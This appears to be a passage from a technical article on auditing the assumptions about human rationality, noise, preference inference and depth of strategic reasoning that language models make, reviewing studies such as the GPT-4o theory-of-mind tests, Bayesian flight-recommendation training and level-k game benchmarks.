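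In the researchers' first story, a man stands in the corner of a room. A closed box is within reach, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what the containers held (nine combinations), what the man believed they held (nine) and which fruit he liked (three, since he always liked at least one). They gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations and recorded the probabilities of "box" and "basket" as its next token.

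Muchovej and colleagues then compared the answers with a rule-based model of human reasoning that combines beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, and with versions of it that lacked one or two of these parts. They repeated the test with a second story that had the same logical structure but involved waiting instead of walking. In it, a man at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with each model, according to a 2025 draft of their paper.

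| Comparison model | Fruit story | Film story |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Costs only | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| Desires and costs | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0% | 25.1% |
| Beliefs only | 0% | 0% |
| Desires only | 0% | 0% |

The full model fits best in both stories, which suggests that GPT-4o considered all three factors. But the fruit story is an easy test. The full model predicts the box in 85% of cases, because crossing the room only makes sense if the man thinks the box holds nothing he likes. A program that always answered "box" would agree with the full model almost as often as GPT-4o did.

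The percentages also show that GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly predictions that people would choose the farther container or the later film without a good reason. The costs-only model always picks the nearer container, the box, so 74.1% agreement with it means that GPT-4o chose the box 180 times and the basket 63 times. Since GPT-4o agreed with the full model 212 times, it must have chosen the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where that was right and in 29 where it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, it chose the later film in all 36 cases where that was right and in 97 where it was wrong.

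GPT-4o may assume that people hardly mind waiting, or five minutes may have seemed too short to get to the film. The wording may also matter. In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, the fruit question is which container the man "would" take fruit from, and the film question is which screening he "should" go to. If the later version kept this difference, comparing the two stories means comparing a prediction with advice.

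The second study measured how well GPT-4o's answers in one story predicted its answers to the matching questions in the other. If GPT-4o applied a single theory to both stories, the correlation should be close to 1, but for predicted actions it was 0.48. Muchovej and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to work backwards from the man's action. The correlation was 0.78 when it inferred his beliefs, 0.18 when it inferred his desires, and 0.39 when it inferred both.

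The third study tested whether GPT-4o's predictions of actions were consistent with its inferences about beliefs and desires in the same story. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own action probabilities to work out what it should infer, then compared this with what it did infer. In the film story, the correlations were 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. In the fruit story, there was no positive correlation. A more lenient test measured how often the inferred belief or desire would lead GPT-4o to predict the action it had just seen. The rate was 56% to 78% in the fruit story and 81% to 89% in the film story, but there were only two possible actions, so random guessing would have matched about half the time.

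The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a consistent theory of mind. Their method overstates the probability of words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "dislikes", but they doubt that this affects the conclusion. The correlation of 0.48 matters most for an audit, because it means a planner fitted to answers about fruit might fail on the same decision about films.

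The researchers tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on a 2026 model, so it is unclear whether current models would do better.

Related tests suggest that they might. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, gave 28 models a game in which objects move between containers while characters come and go. The player has to decide whether a teammate needs to be told what a container holds. When they had to answer without reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched ten human participants at tracking what others knew. But a model could track beliefs in one game without applying the same theory in two different stories.

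### Changes that should make no difference

Changing Maria's name, the order of the options, or the word "path" to "track" should not change the prediction, because none of these affects whether she wants lunch. If the answers change anyway, the researcher has measured prompt noise, which is variation caused by how the question is written rather than by the decision it describes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to identify the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

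The researchers counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. The wide gap between these thresholds is sensible because, with 30 answers per version, the rates for two identical prompts can easily differ by 20 points by chance. They also filtered out behaviour that changes after a trivial rewording, such as the name of a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna.

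An auditor should measure this instability by asking the original question many times with different names, wording and option order, then calculating the standard deviation of the answers. If it is 5 percentage points, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of about 7 points. That is nearly as large as the 8-point drop that the noisy planner predicts when the rewards double, so one pair of questions can't confirm the drop. Three or four wordings each of the original and changed questions would usually be enough. Confirming the 2-point rise from lengthening the quiet path would take nearly 50. Using the same wordings for both questions reduces these numbers because much of the noise cancels out.

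Changing a fact often makes the question longer, and the extra length might affect the answer. Ackerman controlled for this by adding either irrelevant events or further changes in what a character knew. When models answered without reasoning, the irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects, but the changes in knowledge made the models less accurate, which suggests that they were tracking beliefs. Models that reasoned first became less accurate as irrelevant events were added. In the park story, the control for telling Maria about the gate is a sentence of the same length in which she learns something irrelevant, such as the colour of the café's door.

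A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when it should change it. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) made small edits to stories to reverse the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". On two tests, accuracy fell by 17 and 14 points for models trained to imitate correct answers, and by 8 and 5 points for models trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining errors by the reinforcement learning models came from edits that left the right answer unclear, so the researcher should check that each edit changes what the simulated agent would do.

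A model may also recognise a person's belief but fail to use it to predict their behaviour. On a benchmark called SimpleToM, the small model Llama-3.1-8B identified people's mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*). Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised the score to 63.2%. If telling Maria about the gate doesn't change a model's prediction, the researcher should therefore ask the model what Maria knows, and repeat the question with a reminder, before concluding that the model expects people to ignore warnings.

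### Changing the person

The researcher can also keep the decision fixed and change who is making it. Replacing "a person" with a child, an expert or a tired shopper shows whether the language model applies the same theory of rationality to everyone.

Suppose a model gives the snack a probability of 40% for "a person" and 80% for "a six-year-old". The difference may come from an assumption that children look less far ahead, give in more easily, misunderstand the gate, or like snacks more. The queries in the table can separate these explanations. If moving the stand removes most of the difference, the model assumes that children give in to nearby temptation. If explaining the gate removes it, the model assumes that they don't know the rule. Stating that the child values lunch at 15 points and the snack at 5 should remove any difference that comes from tastes.

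An expert should make fewer mistakes in their own field. If the model also predicts fewer mistakes for a chess grandmaster choosing a snack, it may be assuming that clever people make fewer mistakes in general. Doubling the rewards for the tired shopper shows whether the model treats tiredness as a lower β or as more frequent lapses.

To find out whether the model has one theory or several, the researcher fits a planner to each described person and tests it on held-out questions. If the same planner predicts everyone's choices once β is adjusted, the model has one theory with different settings. The model has at least two theories if the child's choices require a short horizon and the adult's require hyperbolic discounting. In that case, its answers about "a person" may average over several types, as in the earlier example of people who always wait and people who never do.

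Mentioning a trait can itself suggest that the trait matters. Calling Maria left-handed should have no effect, so any effect it does have is a baseline for the effect of calling her tired. Cherep and colleagues altered web shops one feature at a time, including prices, ratings and the user's profile. AI shopping agents reacted far more strongly than human shoppers to all of these features. The agents were making their own choices, but a model that is equally sensitive when it predicts other people's choices could exaggerate the difference between a tired shopper and a rested one.

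### Predicting a choice or continuing a story

The main objection to counterfactual queries is that a language model may be predicting how a story continues rather than what a person would choose. Writers seldom mention a snack stand unless a character will visit it, or a one-way gate unless a character will get stuck behind it. A model that had learned these conventions could predict that Maria goes for the snack without assuming anything about her self-control. It might even pass some of the tests, because moving the stand to the far side of the park makes it less prominent in the story as well as less tempting.

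Some evidence suggests that models do follow familiar plots. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude and other models on altered versions of the false-belief test. In the standard test, someone hides an object and leaves, another person moves it, and the question is where the first person will look. The models handled most alterations well, but nearly all the models failed two of them. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, where anyone coming in could see whether it was still there. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look for the flower on the chest.

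De Haan and colleagues argue that the alteration is obvious only to someone who can picture the room, so they don't think Claude was just matching a pattern. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar findings, in which many errors on altered stories came from a weak grasp of the physical world, such as what a person can see through a transparent bag, rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. Adding to the story that Adu can see from the door that the chest is bare could help decide between the two explanations. A model that merely failed to picture the room should now answer correctly, while one that is matching a pattern may still get it wrong.

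A researcher can answer the objection more generally by telling many different stories about the same decision. Maria's problem has a small reward close by, a large one further on, and a rule that taking the first forfeits the second. The same numbers can describe an employee who loses a large bonus by cashing in a small one early, or a player in a board game. They can also appear as a bare list of options with points and delays, which gives a model very little plot to follow. The researcher might write eight stories for each of five decision problems and calculate how much of the variation in the answers comes from the problem and how much from the story. If the model relies on a theory of choice, its answers should depend mostly on the problem, and a planner fitted to six of the stories should predict how the answers shift in the other two.

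A difference between stories may reflect real behavior rather than convention, since people may be more careful with money than with food. Cherep and colleagues suggest a related test of whether an AI agent takes similar risks in shopping and investing when the underlying choice is the same. For predictions about people, a cleaner comparison keeps the subject fixed and changes only the kind of text, for instance by telling Maria's walk as a fable, a news report and a diary entry. Some variation may still be justified, since newspapers rarely report that someone walked to lunch without incident. The researcher can remove that reason by stating in every version that Maria is a visitor chosen at random.

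## What the model infers from simulated users' choices

In the inverse test, the researcher shows a language model a simulated user's choices and asks what the user prefers. The researcher compares the model's answer with the exact observer's after each choice, because a model can reach the right final answer even if it learned much too quickly or slowly.

### Reading β from the speed of updating

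In the simplest case, a user prefers either A or B by one unit. The researcher asks the language model for the probability that the user prefers A, shows it one choice of A, and asks again. Under the Boltzmann model, the choice adds β to the log-odds, so

implied β = log-odds after the choice − log-odds before it

If the model's answer rises from 0.50 to 0.88, the log-odds rise from 0 to ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99, which implies a β of about 2. A rise to 0.73 would imply a β of 1. The implied β also depends on the model's answer before the choice. If A is the cheaper of two flights, the model might start at 0.70, and a rise to 0.88 would then imply a β of only 1.1.

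Showing the model further choices tests whether a single β fits its answers. With a β of 2, a second choice of A should raise the probability to 0.98, and a choice of B should cancel a choice of A, whichever came first. Suppose instead that the model answers 0.88, 0.93 and 0.94 after one, two and three choices of A. The implied β is 2.0 for the first choice, 0.6 for the second and 0.2 for the third. Some decline is reasonable, because the implied β should be lower for the second choice than for the first if the model assumes that some people are more reliable than others. But no mix of reliable and unreliable people would explain the further drop to 0.2.

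A low implied β can also come from the model's poor arithmetic. The researcher can check for this by asking about chips drawn from bags instead of people's choices. Suppose one bag holds 88% red chips and another holds 12%, and someone picks a bag at random and draws a red chip. The probability that it came from the mostly red bag is 0.88. If the model outputs 0.75, it is giving the evidence about 55% of its proper weight in log-odds. If it underweights evidence about people to the same degree, an answer of 0.88 about a user suggests an assumed β of about 3.6, not 2.

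Errors of this kind seem to be common. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models (3 to 70 billion parameters) up to 100 flips of a biased coin and asked them to predict the next flip. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' predictions often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Without a control like this coin task, an auditor might conclude that larger models assume people are more rational, when in fact they overreact to evidence of any kind.

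### When the forward and inverse estimates disagree

The forward test also estimates β. If the language model predicts that someone who prefers A by one unit will choose A with probability 0.88, its prediction implies a β of 2. If it is then shown a choice of A and assigns a probability of only 0.73 to the person preferring A, its inference implies a β of 1. No single planner produces both answers, so once the chip question has ruled out poor arithmetic, we can conclude that the model has no single theory of how people choose. Muchovej and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in GPT-4o's answers about fruit and films.

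The forward estimate matters more for LAIP, because ordinary code does its inference, while the inverse estimate matters more for an assistant that reads a customer's past purchases and suggests the next one. If the two estimates disagree, auditing one system is little help in understanding the other.

### Flight choices by 624 simulated users

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes an inverse test based on booking flights. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. The simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. The user never states their preferences, so the assistant has to infer them from these choices.

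A user's reward for a flight is a weighted sum of its four features. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight on price, for example, means the user likes cheap flights. This gives 625 combinations, or 624 without the user whose weights are all zero. Users always pick the flight with the highest reward, breaking ties at random.

The exact observer in this study is a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It first treats all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, which amounts to assuming an infinite β. It then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores best on that average. The researchers tested each assistant on 100 new sets of flights after every round. The table shows how often each assistant's recommendation matched the user's choice. Guessing would score 33%.

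| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The human figures come from 720 people, who each advised one simulated user from a subset of 48. These people improved more than most of the language models but fell far short of the Bayesian Assistant. All eight models are now old, and the study leaves open whether models trained to reason at length would do better.

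Slow learning can be reasonable. The prompt said that the user's preferences stay the same, but not that the user never makes mistakes, and a model that assumes people make mistakes should learn more slowly than the Bayesian Assistant. Such a model should still keep learning, so a low assumed β can't explain why Gemma 2 9B still scored 37% when Qiu and colleagues extended the conversation to 30 rounds.

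### Knowing the preferences and using them

A model may make a bad recommendation because it failed to infer the user's preferences, or because it inferred them but failed to apply them. To separate these failures, Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the preferences in words. Its accuracy rose only from 37% to 38%, so the model had trouble choosing a flight even when given an estimate of the user's preferences.

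The researchers also asked the models directly about the user, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" An ordinary program then used the answers to pick a flight. Picking flights this way raised final accuracy from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These picks matched Gemma's own recommendations only 46% of the time, and human participants were no more consistent, at 42%.

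For an audit, the questions about preferences are therefore a better inverse test than the recommendations. They still lose some information, because Qiu and colleagues treated the answers about the four features as independent, and separate ratings can't show how an inference about one feature depends on another. For example, if a user picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest, the user may care about price, duration or both, so evidence that price doesn't matter should make duration more likely to matter.

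Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap with film ratings. Their models read descriptions of four types of viewer, saw 50 ratings by a new viewer, and estimated both the viewer's type and the rating of another film. The researchers hid the titles and genres, so the models had to rely on the pattern of ratings. They measured the distance between each model's probabilities and those of an exact observer on a scale from 0 to 100. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was closer to the observer than the 3-billion-parameter one when identifying the viewer's type (45 versus 61), but further away when it had to use that knowledge to predict the rating (53 versus 28). Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the observer knew how each type's ratings were distributed and the models saw only the averages.

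A model can also recommend well without learning anything about the individual user. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. The untrained language models did well with these users from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Most people prefer cheaper flights, so a guess based on the typical traveller was often right. In a separate check, Gemma 2 9B scored about 60% on simulated users whose preferences matched ones these people had stated, compared with 37% across all 624 simulated users.

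In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026), van Steenkiste and Linzen write that models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The models' stated starting beliefs only partly support this. Gemini 1.5 Pro expected users to prefer cheap, short and early flights, but Gemma 2 9B mostly expected them to have no preference, except for fewer stops. An auditor should include simulated users with unusual tastes, such as a preference for long flights, because a model can't do well on them by guessing what most people like.

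### Training on guesses instead of correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then tried to teach three of the smaller models to update properly. They generated ten conversations for each of the 624 users and used two versions for training. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. They trained every model on flights only and tested it on hotels and on real products from a simulated online shop. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

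| Task | Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
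| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The guesses worked better than the correct answers in every row. A likely reason is that the guesses show what an assistant should conclude from the evidence so far. In the first round, the assistant knows nothing about the user, so the correct answer depends on information it doesn't have, and training on that answer rewards the model for a lucky guess.

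Another possible explanation is that mistakes of any kind stop a model from memorising its training data. To test this, the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B reached only 45%, so the Bayesian Assistant's mistakes must have been more useful than random ones.

The transfer to shopping is especially useful because an exact observer for that task would be hard to write. The transfer is incomplete, since models trained directly on shopping did better, reaching 81% to 84%. The hotel task is a weaker test of transfer because it has the same structure as the flight task, with different features.

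*Agentic-Priors* (2026) compared the two approaches on real choice data. It took an initial estimate of a person's preferences from a language model, then either updated that estimate with explicit Bayesian calculations or showed the choices to the model. The explicit calculations were never significantly worse. On four of the datasets, the language model fell further behind as it received more choices, by up to 17 percentage points.

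Training on these users could teach a model that people never make mistakes, because none of the 624 users does. Qiu and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they made simulated users choose a worse flight some of the time, the trained Gemma model was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant at error rates between 10% and 60%. An observer that assumes no errors can rule out the user's true preferences after a single mistake, and the trained model seems to have partly avoided this problem. But accuracy alone doesn't show what β the model assumed.

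### Beliefs inside the trained models

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined how these trained models reach their recommendations, with their main results on Gemma 2 9B. They scored each version by how often it made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant, whether or not that recommendation was right for the user. The version trained on guesses agreed with the Assistant in 84% of cases, and the version trained on correct answers in 69%.

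They then changed the users' choices in three ways. One test set shuffled the order of the first four rounds, which should make no difference if a user's preferences are fixed. The low-noise set replaced one of a user's choices with a random one, and the high-noise set replaced three. Both trained versions agreed less with the Bayesian Assistant on the high-noise set, but their agreement didn't change significantly on the shuffled or low-noise sets. The Bayesian Assistant predicted the user's choice 81% of the time on the original and shuffled sets, 68% with low noise and 42% with high noise.

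The noisy sets show how the models perform with unreliable evidence, but not whether they detect that it is unreliable. The paper does not describe giving the Bayesian Assistant a noisier model of the user for these sets, so a language model that detected the random choices and gave them less weight might agree less with the Assistant.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations, to recover the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about each of the user's preferences. In both trained versions, these beliefs became readable in the middle layers. The recovered beliefs were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's in the version trained on guesses than in the version trained on correct answers, with KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.40 before the final choice. The probes recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

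A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The researchers therefore inserted a belief, such as a strong preference for short flights, by mixing in activations from conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant held that belief. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.50. The version trained on guesses scored 0.77, and the version trained on correct answers scored 0.52.

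Next, the researchers swapped beliefs between the two versions. The score of the version trained on correct answers rose from 0.52 to 0.61, while the score of the version trained on guesses fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs helped the version trained on correct answers, but it still made less use of them than the other version did. When an ordinary program made the recommendations from the beliefs that the probes recovered, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose by 9 percentage points for the version trained on correct answers, but by only 2 for the version trained on guesses.

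Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on guesses improves both a model's beliefs and its use of them. The evidence for improved use is weaker in other models. Inserting beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B, although Qwen also improved on the flight task after training. Qwen may store its beliefs in a form that this method can't change, or make its recommendations in some other way.

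### A β that describes the recommendation

Tsvilodub and colleagues also report a β of 4, which describes how decisively the models recommend flights, not how reliable the models assume users are. The trained versions gave their preferred flight an average probability of 0.74 and 0.72, while the Bayesian Assistant with β set to 1 gave its preferred flight only 0.46. Of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, a β of 4 brought the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations closest to the models'.

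The two kinds of β belong to different formulas:

P(assistant recommends o) ∝ exp(β_assistant × expected value of o)

P(user chooses o) ∝ exp(β_user × value of o to the user)

Suppose a user picks A once, and the model infers with probability 0.60 that the user prefers A by one unit. This implies a β_user of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.4, so the model treats the user as very unreliable. A's expected value is higher than B's by 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.2. If the model then recommends A with probability 0.69, its β_assistant is 4, so it acts on its best guess much more consistently than it assumes the user acts on their preferences.

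*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fits behaviour with a model that separates how a person or language model accumulates evidence from how they turn the resulting beliefs into choices. In its task, one of four cues is biased, and the player samples the cues before naming the biased one. An inverse audit needs the same separation, and can get it by asking the audited language model for its beliefs instead of its recommendation.

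### An experiment with users of known reliability

No published study appears to have measured how β_user in a language model's inferences changes with the users' true noise level. In a simple experiment, a researcher could create users with several values of β and give each one a history of 20 choices in which their preference was already known. For example, a user might say they want the cheaper of two flights that differ only in price, with the cheaper one worth one unit more to them. The history would show how often that user chooses against a known preference. The researcher would then show the model one or two of the user's choices involving a new preference, such as window or aisle seats, and ask what the user prefers.

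The table shows the answers an exact observer would give if the user preferred one seat to the other by one unit and the observer knew the user's β.

| User's β | Expected mistakes in the 20 earlier choices | Probability of a window preference after one window choice | After two window choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

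If the language model answers 0.88 after one window choice for all four users, it assumes a β of 2 for everyone and ignores their histories. If its answers follow the third column, it estimates each user's reliability from their history. The researcher should also run the test without any history to measure the model's default β. Another run should include a sentence that states how often the user picks the better option. If the model adapts to the stated rate but not to the history, it can use information about reliability but does not infer it from behaviour.

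Another check is to vary how much is at stake in the choice. A noisy user's choice between two options that differ by only 0.1 units should hardly change the model's answer. Qiu and colleagues tested something similar by selecting flights that revealed more or less about the user. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose steadily as the flights became more informative, but the untrained Gemma 2 9B's did not.

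Noisy users' choices were harder to interpret in the simulations by Stanley and colleagues, so the researcher should simulate many users at each noise level and fit one β to the whole group's results.

### Inferring what a learner does not know

Inverse tests can also cover what a model infers about an agent's beliefs. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), Harootonian, Ho and colleagues had language models act as teachers. A simulated learner moves down a network of linked points, collecting a reward at each point, but knows only some of the links. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path, then reveals one link to help the learner earn more next time.

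In one example, the learner earns 4 points, including 1 for the last step, although a different last step would have earned 3. A learner who always takes the best path they know must not have known about that step. Revealing it to them raises the total to 6.

The researchers fitted several models of teaching to each language model's choices. The Bayes-optimal teacher uses inverse planning to infer which links the learner probably knows, then reveals the link with the highest expected benefit. A weaker version assumes only that the learner knew the links on the path they took, and infers nothing from the better paths they passed up. Simpler teachers ignore the learner's knowledge. One reveals a link between points with high rewards.

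The Bayes-optimal teacher was the best overall fit for most of the language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results were more mixed for o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Human teachers fell into two groups, one that seemed to reason about the learner and one that seemed to follow the rewards.

Harootonian and colleagues caution that a good fit doesn't prove that a model infers what the learner knows. A simple rule often picks the same link as inverse planning, and a model could have learned a more complicated rule that imitates inverse planning on these networks. In their second experiment, before teaching, some models had to name three links that the learner probably didn't know. The models generally chose sensible links, but making these inferences didn't reliably improve their later teaching, though it did improve people's teaching.

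The main limitation for an audit of assumptions about rationality is that the teacher was prompted to assume that the learner took the best path available. The study therefore tests whether models can reason about a perfectly rational learner, not whether they expect learners to be rational. The fitted β doesn't measure that expectation either, because it describes how consistently the teacher picks the most useful link.

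To make the task test the default assumption, the researcher could remove the sentence about the best path and compute the ideal advice for learners with several values of β. If a learner sometimes takes a wrong turn, a missed reward is weaker evidence of a missing link, so the best link to reveal may change. The language model's advice would show how reliable it assumes the learner to be, as long as the researcher chooses networks where the ideal advice depends on β.

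## Simulated opponents and the depth of reasoning attributed to them

In a game, the best action depends on what the other players do, so the planner needs a rule for what a player expects of the others. Level-k reasoning is a standard one. A level-0 player does not reason about the others. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In an audit, depth of reasoning is another attributed parameter, alongside β and the planning horizon.

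The usual example is a guessing game. Many players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. The guess approaches 0 as the number of steps grows, but people stop much earlier. First guesses in Nagel's 1995 laboratory experiment averaged 36.73. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) fits this result with an average of 1.12 steps of reasoning.

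### Why a guess is weak evidence of a belief

Suppose a language model plays this game and guesses 22. If it is best-responding to its belief, it expects an average of about 33, so it assumes the other players are at level 1. But it might expect an average of 50 and miscalculate, or repeat a number from an article about the game. The researcher can avoid this problem by asking the model what it expects the others to guess.

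People often fail to best-respond to their own beliefs. Across thirteen games in *S Equilibrium* (2023), only 63.8% of people's choices were best responses to their stated beliefs. Language models have the same problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used probes to recover three open-weight models' beliefs about hidden facts in a game, such as an opponent's strategy or cards. Acting optimally on those beliefs would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that identifying the opponent helped a model reach the best action but wasn't strictly necessary, so a good choice doesn't show that the model identified its opponent.

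Stated forecasts also contain errors. In four of the five tests by Sobotka and colleagues, the models' stated beliefs were less accurate than the beliefs the probes recovered.

A forecast alone also doesn't show how many steps of reasoning a model attributes to its opponents, because the forecast depends on what the model thinks level-0 (non-strategic) players do. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) examined people's beliefs about the average level-0 guess. Only 13 of 35 beliefs were exactly 50, compared with 21 of 36 in an earlier study. A forecast of 22.2 could therefore mean one step of reasoning from a level-0 guess of 33.3, two from 50 or three from 75. The researcher can separate these explanations by changing the target from two-thirds of the average to one-half, as long as the level-0 guess stays the same.

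| Expected level-0 average | Level attributed to the others | Forecast when the target is two-thirds | Forecast when the target is one-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 1 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| 75 | 3 | 22.2 | 9.4 |

### Games in which each level has its own answer

Some games can't reveal how deeply a player reasons. Suppose two people have to divide ten items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims seven, a level-1 player claims the remaining three, and a level-2 player claims seven again, so levels 0 and 2 can't be told apart by their claims.

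Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built four games that avoid such repeats up to level 9 or 10. One adapts the 11–20 money request game described in *General Social Agents* (2025). In the original, each player asks for 11 to 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar changed the range to 50–70 and put the main bonus on asking for exactly two less, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the published solution.

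A model could still find the pattern after one step and subtract two each time without thinking about the opponent. The fourth game, Ring 11–20, guards against this. Five players sit in a ring and each choose a number from 1 to 20, which is also their basic payoff. They earn 10 extra for being exactly 3 below their left neighbour, or 3 extra for being exactly 7 above their right neighbour. Levels 0 to 3 choose 20, 17, 14 and 11. Against neighbours who choose 11, subtracting 3 again and choosing 8 would earn 18, while choosing 18 would earn 21. Level 4 therefore chooses 18, and a model that kept subtracting 3 would get it wrong.

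The four models in the study played against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's depth, much like the told condition for simulated agents. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to infer the depth from them. The table shows how often the models chose the answer one level above the opponent's, with the least noisy histories.

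| Game | Depth stated: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Depth stated: Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro | Depth learned from history: all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money request | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1% | 71.1–86.7% | 55–65.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually calculated each step correctly but stopped one step early against opponents at level 4 or above. Its forecasts of the opponent were one level too low, and its actions were consistent with those forecasts. The prompts described levels 0 to 3 in ordinary words but identified higher levels by number, so the errors may come from the change in wording rather than the extra depth.

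The very low scores in the third column are probably due largely to the scoring. The histories contained Boltzmann noise, but Zhang and Sarkar counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to an opponent without noise. In the auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. A level-3 opponent usually bids 3, so the correct answer under this scoring is 4. But even in the least noisy histories, this opponent bids 4 about 23% of the time and more than 4 about 13% of the time, according to the formula. Against this opponent, a bid of 4 earns 5.0 on average and a bid of 5 earns 5.9. A model that responded perfectly to the history would therefore bid 5 and be marked one level off, and allowing for one-level errors does raise the auction scores to between 77.5% and 89.5%.

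The gap is wider in the demand game, where two players claim shares of a prize of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80% of their claim and the other gets nothing. Against a noisy level-3 opponent, claiming 16, the answer scored as correct, earns about 5.7 on average, while claiming 13 earns about 9.4. Noise hardly matters in the money request game, because the same opponent makes the expected choice about 95% of the time.

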